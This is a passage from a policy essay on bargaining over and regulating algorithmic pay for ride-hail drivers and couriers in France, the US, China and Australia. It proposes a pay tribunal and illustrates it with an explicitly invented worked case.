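This gives drivers some control over what they see, but it doesn't raise any price. A driver who sets the figure high may get fewer offers. Drivers also have to tell the platform roughly the lowest pay they would accept, and a company that personalised pay could use that to decide how little to offer. No evidence shows that Uber does this, but a safe version of the tool would need a rule barring the company from using drivers' choices to calculate prices.

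None of these three pay measures changes the platform's formula. Drivers have continued to protest, most recently on 27 January 2026. Lottiaux, a member of parliament, passed on their complaint that ARPE was inactive in a written question to the transport minister, *Mobilisation des chauffeurs de VTC*. In July the government increased the number of representatives each workers' organisation can appoint and improved their compensation, according to Eurofound's *France's government and platform employment authority (ARPE) decree on resources* (2026).

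### Massachusetts and California: bargaining for a whole industry

In November 2024 Massachusetts voters approved a ballot measure that lets ride-hail drivers form a union and bargain while remaining contractors, who have no right to bargain collectively under federal law. A union must show support from 25% of active drivers. The App Drivers Union began organising in January 2025 and reached 32% support, according to GBH's *Mass. rideshare drivers become first in the U.S. to unionize* (2026).

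The Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations certified the union on 22 May 2026 as the only representative of all of the state's roughly 70,000 drivers. The certificate covers talks on pay rates, hours and other working conditions with Uber, Lyft, three smaller companies and any that enter the market later.

California's AB 1340, passed in 2025, has a similar aim. According to the law firm Proskauer, a union with the support of 10% of active drivers can get contact details for the rest, and one with 30% can become their statewide representative. An active driver is one whose ride count over six months is at least the median among drivers with 20 or more rides. The state's Public Employment Relations Board confirmed in August 2026 that the California Gig Workers Union had reached 30%, and the union gained official recognition in September after a 30-day wait. Employment Practices Solutions'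 *Three States Pass Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (2026) lists Illinois as another state with such a law.

Under the California law, the companies behind an agreement must account for at least 80% of rides and include the two largest, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Uber and Lyft can therefore each block an agreement. The Board also has to approve the terms. A company that later grows large enough to come under the law is immediately bound by the agreement, which makes it harder to escape a negotiated rate by moving work to another firm, as Australian freight companies did in 2016.

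The first version of the law did not let anyone appeal the Board's rulings on unfair practices. A 2026 bill, AB 2682, allows appeals within 30 days, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

So far both unions have won the right to negotiate. After certification, a Massachusetts union official told GBH that the union wanted "a better portion of the fare" and would survey drivers about their other priorities. At the end of September, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (Leathley, 2026) still described what drivers hoped to get from the talks.

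Both unions can bargain for more than a minimum. Since the Massachusetts talks cover rates of pay, drivers there could ask for a published rate card, the inputs to Uber's formula or a ban on using their past refusals to set pay. Uber could refuse, so how much drivers learn about the software depends on how much pressure they can apply. It would be easier for drivers to check that they were getting a larger share of the fare than to check that Uber was keeping a promise about its algorithm.

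### China: agreements on the algorithm

*Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers* (Li, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the Shanghai government brokered China's first agreement on platform algorithms and labour rules, with the food delivery company Ele.me. In September Ele.me signed another, covering more than 4 million couriers and other workers. The company promised to improve its pricing models and supervise the firms that supply its couriers, according to *Ele.me Plans Nationwide Coverage of Pension and Medical Insurance Subsidies* (Deep News, 2025), which relays the account of Shanghai's official union federation.

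Ten riders took part in the September talks, according to Tiger Brokers' *Algorithm Negotiations Safeguard Safety and Fairness for Gig Workers*. Ele.me agreed to consider traffic controls and weather when assigning orders, and to replace penalties for lateness with rewards. *Workers have a say on digital rules through collective bargaining* reports that Meituan, a rival, signed a provincial agreement in Hebei.

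In February 2026 China's internet regulator told 19 platforms to fix problems on a "negative list" of practices, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026). In May Meituan announced 13 measures, including more openness about how it assigns orders and wider consultation with riders, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). New national rules require platforms to negotiate limits on working hours with unions or workers' representatives, and the app must stop sending orders to a courier who reaches the limit. The Next Web reports that platforms must ask for workers' views before they change their labour rules and display the new ones for at least seven days.

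These talks deal with the software more directly than the Australian order or the French pay agreements do. But a promise to improve a pricing model gives a courier no figure to check a payment against. Most of what is known about the resulting agreements comes from the companies, local government and the official unions.

Independent observers doubt that couriers had much say. China bans independent unions, and people who try to organise can go to prison. For that reason, Human Rights Watch's *Gig Workers in China Need More Than Promises* (2026) gives little weight to the government's latest pledges. China Labour Bulletin's *The Platform Economy*, written before the 2025 agreements, found that the official union had failed to organise platform workers and recalled the 2021 arrest of Chen Guojiang, who campaigned for delivery riders. The reports name Xiao Shuixian as both chair of Ele.me's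 company union and the company's Communist Party secretary. Couriers may still benefit if the state wants safer roads and fewer complaints, but they cannot replace the people who negotiate for them.

### Does competition law allow it?

Businesses that agree on a minimum price usually break competition law, and a self-employed driver is legally a business. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, described the drivers' agreements as deals between federations of companies. ARPE asked for the authority's opinion on the December 2023 agreement before extending it to the whole sector. The authority, which had not examined such an agreement before, found that it did not in itself harm competition. This was a fairly easy case because each driver chooses a minimum alone, whereas a common rate per kilometre for all drivers would be a harder one.

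American states rely on an exemption from federal antitrust law for arrangements that a state sets up and supervises. California's legislature said it wanted the exemption to apply, which is one reason the Board has the power to approve agreements. The drawback for drivers is that they cannot settle terms with Uber and Lyft without the Board's approval. Australia largely avoids the problem because the Commission imposes the rate, rather than drivers fixing it among themselves.

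The objection also has a weakness as an argument about fairness, because Uber already sets one pay system for thousands of drivers who are supposed to be separate businesses. Competition between drivers lowers a platform's labour costs, and the law can leave that advantage in place or let drivers bargain against it.

### Who speaks for the workers?

A union can win the right to represent all drivers with the support of a small minority. In California, about half of the drivers with at least 20 rides count as active, because the cutoff is the median number of rides. If 100,000 drivers have made 20 rides, about 50,000 are active, and signatures from 30% of them, or 15,000, are enough. In Massachusetts, 32% of active drivers would be 22,400 people even if all 70,000 drivers had counted as active. *California Uber, Lyft drivers set to form union* (Aere, 2026) reports from San Diego that some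 drivers oppose their new union.

Low thresholds are defensible because drivers have no shared workplace where an organiser could meet them, and the company holds the list of names. People who drive a few hours a month also have less at stake than those who rely on driving to pay their rent, so it is reasonable to count only regular drivers. Drivers who did not sign may never have heard of the union, and the figures do not distinguish them from opponents. A vote on the final terms would show whether the drivers bound by those terms accept them.

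The risk that platforms will dominate the process is more serious. One platform association, whose main member was Uber, and only two of the seven drivers' unions in the talks signed the French agreement on a chosen minimum. *Transport public particulier de personnes à l'ère des plateformes et du VTC* (2026), a report by the think tank Institut Sapiens, uses ARPE as its example of suspected anti-competitive practice in a market with one dominant company. Uber and Lyft also backed California's law.

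In Australia, the two largest companies helped to write the order. One clause of the draft would have let them keep their existing accident insurance without buying more. The agreed rates were lower than those the union was seeking for parcel couriers, according to FairWork Mate's *Application by Transport Workers' Union of Australia* (2026). Amazon asked for a further hearing, but the panel refused because the written submissions were thorough and no other party supported the request.

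A company that has agreed to a rate is less likely to fight it. The road tribunal's 2015 order for truck drivers was more ambitious but lasted only two weeks. The food delivery order has taken effect with support from Uber Eats and DoorDash, and the Commission can raise the rates later. The Commission's panel had to hold a public consultation and could have rejected the deal, a safeguard that private bargaining lacks. Whether couriers got a good deal depends on what they were earning before, and the companies have much better data on that than the union.

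### Prices and jobs

Employers' groups and platforms warn that higher minimum pay raises prices and leaves less work. Riley expects this argument and replies that Australian couriers will still have weaker protection than similar workers in Britain and New Zealand, where the highest courts have upheld claims to minimum wages. This reply addresses fairness but does not show that customers will keep ordering.

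The size of the increase matters more. The driver in the Ombudsman's first example was earning $30 an engaged hour, so her pay rises by 6.7%. On a 20-minute delivery that is 67 cents, which few customers would notice. In Seattle, base pay per delivery more than doubled and demand fell. If Australian pay was already close to the new minimum, the order should eliminate few jobs, but it will not help couriers much. The union's national secretary, Michael Kaine, has promised "life-transforming wage increases", according to The Independent. Increases that large would make the warnings about prices more plausible.

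The order has applied only since August, so there are no results yet to settle this. Seattle's experience suggests looking first at waiting time. Australian platforms must record the hours each courier spends on deliveries and the time when the courier is not engaged. If those records include time spent waiting for offers, the Commission could use them in its review to see whether a higher rate per delivery has left couriers with fewer deliveries.

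## How a tribunal for algorithmic rates could work

The authorities in Australia, France and the United States can set minimum pay or supervise negotiations, but none has yet examined a platform's pay formula and ordered a change to it. Researchers and campaigners have proposed features of a body that could do this. Most of their proposals concern decisions such as refusing a loan or closing an account, so how they would apply to pay is partly inference.

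*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that people in the United States should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to general regulation of the systems. It distinguishes contestation rules, which fix details such as notice and deadlines in advance, from contestation standards, which state only that people may contest a decision and leave the details to whoever applies them. It also distinguishes procedures that include grounds on which a complaint can succeed from those that don't. The table applies both distinctions to a driver's pay.

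| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The platform must answer a pay complaint within 14 days | The same deadline, and the driver wins if past refusals lowered the offer |
| Standard | Drivers may contest a price | Drivers may contest an unfair price, and the tribunal decides what is unfair |

The Platform Work Directive's right to review is mostly procedural, because it sets a two-week deadline but doesn't define a fair price. A pay tribunal would also need substantive grounds for its decisions, since, as Crompton objected to Kettle, economics cannot determine what wage is fair. It would be safer for a legislature or a collective agreement to define what is fair, and for the tribunal to check whether the formula meets that definition. The ordinary-worker test divided the task the same way.

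International law doesn't yet give workers grounds to challenge a low rate. Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), they can ask for a review when a platform withholds money it owes them or closes their account, but not because the rate is low. In *Making Gig Work Pay*, Subasinghe, legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, argues for a broader reading, in which platforms should have to disclose the parameters of their pay formulas and the article on personal data should require a ban on using workers' behaviour to set individual pay. The convention doesn't explicitly include either requirement, so a government could ratify it without adopting them.

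### Whose complaint, and about what

Lyons and colleagues, cited in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), say a policy on contesting decisions should specify what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable, and what type of review applies. For pay, who should bring a complaint depends largely on what it is about.

A driver can prove a claim for unpaid delay money with their own records, so they can bring it alone and one official can decide it on paper. A driver who thinks the formula itself is unfair needs to see other drivers' offers and hire an expert, and the few pounds at stake on one trip would not cover the expert's fee. That kind of complaint should come from a union or, where there is none, a group of perhaps 50 drivers.

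Published proposals support both routes. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. Stewart designed the right to test a decision for individuals to use, but expects union representatives, legal aid lawyers and publicly funded testers would have to do much of the work. Durham's coal trade also kept general and local disputes separate.

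### Who sits and who checks the figures

A platform tribunal could follow the British trade boards, with one nominee from each side and an independent chair, but it would need to choose the platform's nominee carefully. When one company dominates a market, its nominee would be judging that company's formula, and a nominee from a rival might learn the dominant company's secrets. A modern version of the Wolverhampton carpenters' conflict-of-interest rule would bar current employees of any platform, and of the union that brought the case, from serving.

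The chair should serve for several years, as the impartial chairman in Chicago's clothing factories did, because someone who already knew how the platform's records worked would find each new case easier.

The panel also needs its own statistician with access to the full records. As in cotton spinning, the union and the platform could each have an expert, who here would check the statistician's work. DLA Piper's *Draft legislative proposal for the Platform Work Act open for consultation* describes a Dutch bill that would let workers' representatives seek expert advice when a platform substantially changes its system. Khovanskaya and colleagues found a similar role in union manuals from the 1940s to the 1960s, which taught unions to obtain data, contest rates and take part selectively in management's methods. If a union tests a formula but doesn't help write it, it remains free to support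 a member who objects.

### Records, including declined offers

Each offer, accepted or not, would need an entry in the kind of decision trail that Negrón's memo for the Federation of American Scientists proposes for payroll systems. The entry should include the trip, the price, the driver's answer, the software version and any data about the driver that the formula used.

The records also need a number for each trip and a permanent code for each driver, because researchers have had difficulty without them. Chicago's public records don't identify drivers, so Dang and colleagues had to simulate plausible working days. Binns and colleagues found no trip number in Uber's files and had to match payments to trips by their timestamps. The driver code need not expose anyone, since in the Oxford study Worker Info Exchange could trace a code back to a driver but the researchers could not.

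Stewart proposes that companies keep such logs for three years and that missing records count against them. Drivers could see their own records and the main parameters, unions could see totals by area and type of trip, and only the experts and the panel would see the full file. NELP's *Federal Bill Would Level the Playing Field for Workers* describes a US bill from July 2025 that would make platforms tell workers what data they collect and how they use it to set pay and offer work. These disclosures would help a union decide whether to complain, but the panel would still need the logs to check them.

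### Proof, deadlines and remedies

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the burden of proof should fall on the company that operates the system. Stewart would first require the person to show a suspicious difference, which would create a presumption that the company can rebut. German equal pay law already works somewhat like this. According to Global Workplace Insider, the Federal Labour Court has confirmed that a comparison with a single male colleague can raise a presumption of sex discrimination in pay. Two men with different refusal rates could not use that rule, so a legislature would have to extend it to cover them.

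The threshold should be higher for app offers than for salaries, to rule out location errors and chance. A consistent gap over about 20 shared trips would be a fair starting point. The platform would then have to explain the gap from its records.

Stewart gives people 30 days to ask for a test of a decision. That suits a complaint about one trip, but drivers may need months to notice that a new formula pays less, so a union should have perhaps six months. The platform should also give a month's notice of a new formula, as Nottingham's hosiery board required for a change in price. A ruling should apply to later versions of the software, or the platform could avoid it by updating the software.

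Back pay requires an estimate of what drivers would otherwise have earned. *FareShare* (2025) describes a tool that helps organisers estimate lost wages for drivers whose accounts a platform wrongly closed, based on their earnings in the previous 12 weeks, as state policy requires. This method would be less accurate for estimating pay lost to a new formula, because earnings in the 12 weeks before Christmas are a poor guide to earnings in January. Rerunning the formula on stored offers would be more accurate. The panel could also order a corrected formula or, if the platform fails to produce one, a return to the previous rate.

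### A constructed case: the drivers' union against a new formula

This case is invented, including the law, and its figures were chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. A city has 5,000 drivers and one platform, whose rate card pays a driver £2 a trip plus £1 a mile and 10p a minute, with no surge. On 2 March the platform replaces the card with an undisclosed formula. The city's law has three requirements:

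- An ordinary driver must earn at least £12 per logged-in hour after running costs.
- The platform may not use a driver's past behaviour to set pay.
- Drivers must be able to estimate offers from published information, with a typical error of no more than 15% of the average offer.

The union complains on 27 April, eight weeks after the change. The panel's statistician receives the full records of 1,000 randomly chosen drivers for the eight weeks before the change and the eight weeks after it, plus every offer for 100,000 trips that the app showed to several drivers at once.

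The statistician finds the usual price by sorting the offers by type of trip and averaging each group, which produces something like the price lists of the cotton trade.

| Type of trip | Share of trips | Rate card | Usual offer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles, 10 minutes | 50% | £5.00 | £5.60 |
| 7.5 miles, 30 minutes | 40% | £12.50 | £12.00 |
| 20 miles, 45 minutes | 10% | £26.50 | £22.80 |
| Average | | £10.15 | £9.88 |

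The average trip pays 27p less. The platform objects that the sampled drivers took unusually long trips. If the true shares of trips by length were 60%, 35% and 5%, the average would be £8.70 under both systems, so there would be no cut. The statistician can settle this by counting every trip in the city.

**Hourly pay for an ordinary driver.** The statistician leaves out anyone with fewer than 100 trips, much as the trade boards ignored learners. The remaining drivers averaged 1.6 trips per logged-in hour before the change and 1.5 after it. Running costs are £3 an hour, so hourly pay has fallen from

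1.6 × £10.15 − £3 = £13.24

to

1.5 × £9.88 − £3 = £11.82.

That is 18p below the legal minimum, and every part of the calculation is open to dispute.

| Assumption | Hourly pay after costs | Meets the £12 minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| The statistician's estimate | £11.82 | No |
| The platform's figure for costs, £2.80 an hour | £12.02 | Yes |
| Trips per hour stay at 1.6 | £12.81 | Yes |
| Engaged time only (about 40 minutes in each hour) | £17.84 | Yes |

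The platform says waits grew because it recruited more drivers, not because of the formula. That would matter if the union had to prove that the formula caused the fall in pay, but this law sets a minimum whatever the cause. The law also counts logged-in time, so the £17.84 figure does not apply. The dispute over costs is harder to settle because a difference of 20p an hour would change the outcome. The sample also has a margin of error. If drivers' hourly pay typically varies by £3, that margin is about 19p either way, so the true figure could just reach £12. Checking all 5,000 drivers would remove that doubt.

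**Pay differences between drivers.** For each shared trip, the statistician compares the offers that different drivers received at the same moment, after adjusting for the distance to the pick-up and the type of car. Lasting differences between drivers account for 2% of all the variation in offers. This sounds negligible, but offers typically vary by £5.57 around their average, so the typical difference between a driver's offers and the average for the same trips is

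√0.02 × £5.57 = 79p.

A driver paid 79p a trip less than the average loses about £100 a month over 130 trips. The statistician then shuffles the drivers' codes at random and repeats the calculation. The difference almost vanishes, so chance is unlikely to explain the original difference.

To find the cause, the statistician takes 2,000 stored offers, changes only the driver's refusal rate from 5% to 40%, and runs them through the software again. The average offer rises by 45p. Refusals therefore affect pay, but they explain only 45p of the 79p, and the platform has to account for the rest. The platform could defend the 45p by arguing that choosy drivers cancel less often after accepting, which saves it money. This law does not allow that defence, but under a law that did, the panel would have to check whether the saving was worth 45p.

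The price lists offer no precedent for this part because they gave everyone the same price. Equal pay cases are closer, but the claimant usually has one or a few colleagues for comparison and cannot rerun the employer's decision.

**The error in predicting pay.** Like the particulars clause, this test asks whether workers can calculate what a job should pay. Under the card they could do so exactly. Using only the type of trip, the statistician can now explain 89% of the variation in offers, and the platform cites this as proof that pay is predictable. The typical error is still

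√(1 − 0.89) × £5.57 = £1.85,

or 19% of the average offer. Both sides are describing the same result.

The platform adds that errors cancel out over a shift. If the errors were independent, they would come to about £6.40 over 12 trips, or 5% of earnings of £118.56. The union replies that they are not independent, because a quiet evening lowers every offer. The statistician could check this by measuring how much each driver's hourly earnings vary within a week, as Li and colleagues did for Lyft drivers. The platform could also say that drivers see the price before they accept. But drivers then know only what one trip pays, not whether it is worth going out that evening.

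On 29 June, 17 weeks after the change, the panel upholds all three complaints. It accepts the £3 figure for costs because the platform's estimate leaves out cleaning and phone bills. It orders the platform to raise the formula's rates enough to meet the minimum, stop using refusals, and publish how much demand and destination add to each type of trip. With that information, drivers could explain 97% of the variation in pay, and their typical error would fall to 96p, or about 10%.

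Each driver gets the larger of two sums in back pay. At 20 logged-in hours a week, the hourly shortfall comes to

17 × 20 × £0.18 = £61.20.

A driver who refuses 5% of offers, against an average of 26%, has lost about 27p a trip if the effect of refusals is steady. At 30 trips a week, that is

17 × 30 × £0.27 = £137.70.

The panel awards no money for unpredictability, because nobody can put a figure on the loss.

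The union had also asked for the old rate card back. The panel refuses, because half of all trips now pay 60p more. But if the platform does not fix the formula within 28 days, it must pay the higher of the old and new prices for every trip.

### Where the precedents stop helping

Nottingham's hosiery board could negotiate thousands of prices because they stayed fixed for a time. New York's delivery apps handle about 470,000 orders a day, so a platform operating in many cities may set millions of prices a day. No committee can negotiate them one by one. A panel can only test patterns in a sample, so a driver with an unusually bad offer may win nothing if the formula as a whole passes.

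The old lists were public, so any spinner could see when an employer departed from them. A panel on platform rates would first have to reconstruct the list from the platform's records. That list may also be out of date by the hearing, because a platform can change its formula at any time, and software that learns from new trips may change without anyone deciding on a new price. In the invented case, the panel rules on results and on the use of particular data, which can still be tested after an update, but it could not rule on a price as a cotton conference could.

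Independent measurement would also be weaker than in the mines. The miners' checkweighman stood beside the scale, but the panel's statistician would work from the platform's logs. The panel could compare a sample of those logs with records from drivers' phones, which could separately store the time and price of each offer. This would not detect unfair matching, which shows up only in the platform's records.

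### Objections

#### Cost and delay

A tribunal could be overwhelmed by small complaints. Stewart points out that about 4% of American consumers with credit files dispute an entry each year, at an estimated handling cost of $5 to $10 per dispute. Drivers receive far more decisions than borrowers do. At 130 trips a month and a 26% refusal rate, the 5,000 drivers in the invented city would see about 10.5 million offers a year. If they contested one in a thousand, the tribunal would handle 10,500 complaints a year, at a cost of up to $105,000 by Stewart's estimate. That is affordable only if most of them are simple claims that a clerk can check against the record.

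Storage is also cheap. At a kilobyte each, records of 10 million offers a day would take up about 11 terabytes after three years, which fits on a few hard drives. Expert time is the main cost, so the tribunal should hear one collective case about a formula instead of thousands of cases about the individual prices it produces.

Delay is harder to fix, as it was in the coalfields. A driver who gives up after six weeks gains little from a ruling that comes later. Back pay from the day the formula changed would at least stop the platform from profiting by dragging out the case, and the panel could order a temporary minimum payment while it decides.

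#### Gaming

Drivers could exploit a published formula, for example by logging off together to make an area look short of cars. They could also refuse certain trips, as they did under the surge multiplier, but a formula like Garg and Nazerzadeh's gives them less reason to, without relying on secrecy. A formula that does not use a driver's past behaviour is also harder for one driver to manipulate.

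A more serious problem is that the platform could game the tests by running one formula for them and another for real offers. Stewart compares this to emissions fraud and proposes unannounced audits, logs that show whether test requests are treated differently, and penalties if they are. A panel could also compare the software's test results with the prices drivers received for the same trips. If the two differed and the company didn't explain why, that would count against it.

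#### Trade secrets

The ILO convention requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. Bot Populi argues that the practical value of the convention's protections will depend on how far governments defer to claims of secrecy. A tribunal that accepted every such claim could not examine a platform's pay formula.

Like the iron trade's sworn accountant, the panel's statistician could report how refusals affect pay while keeping the formula secret. Stewart would also limit each person to 50 tests. The platform would still lose some secrecy, because a public ruling must give reasons. But if the secret is that the platform pays less to people who refuse less, workers' interest in knowing it outweighs the platform's interest in hiding it.

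#### Market-clearing prices

A tribunal that froze prices would remove the benefits of surge pricing, and passengers would wait longer at busy times. The panel in the invented case leaves demand-based pricing alone and restricts only the use of personal data and low hourly pay. Its order for an extra 18p an hour adds 12p to the average trip, about 1% of the driver's pay.

Larger increases could do more damage. WageIndicator's *The Impact of a Minimum Rate in the Platform Economy* (2026) reports computer simulations at Delft University of Technology in which a minimum rate could significantly disrupt the market, although the researchers concluded that a fair wage was possible with bold political decisions. Simulation results depend on assumptions about how workers and customers behave, but Seattle's longer waits are a real example of the risk. A tribunal should therefore check waiting times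 again a few months after it raises a rate, and be able to change its order.

Banning platforms from using drivers' refusals to set their pay could also shut out drivers who will work only for higher offers. The tribunal could let the platform raise the offer for a trip that nobody accepts, as long as every driver nearby sees the higher offer.

#### Simpler alternatives

Many campaigners would rather ban the practice. In *The human price of dynamic pay*, a report for the TUC, Sharp calls for an end to dynamic pay, arguing that it undermines collective bargaining because it leaves no wage rate to negotiate. Sharp also wants unions to have collective rights to workers' data. In the United States, Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* proposes banning the use of real-time data to automate pay calculations. Groundwork Collaborative's *New State Regulatory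 Framework for Surveillance Pricing and Wage Discrimination* (2025), developed by a coalition including Dubal and Teachout, presents a similar plan for state governments.

A pay floor is the better tool when the complaint is simply that pay is too low, and most drivers would get the money sooner than through a tribunal. But a floor of £12 an hour doesn't help a driver who earns £15 and would have earned £18 with a different refusal rate.

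Whether a ban is simpler depends on its scope. If the law prohibits only personalised pay, somebody must still find out whether a platform has used a driver's history, which takes the same records, expert and hearing as the invented case. The tribunal would then enforce the ban. If the law prohibits all trip-by-trip pricing, the rate card returns and drivers can check their own pay with a calculator, an advantage no tribunal could match. Drivers would lose extra pay for remote destinations and busy evenings, unless the card included published supplements for them. The union and the platform would still have to agree on the card's rates or find somebody to set them.
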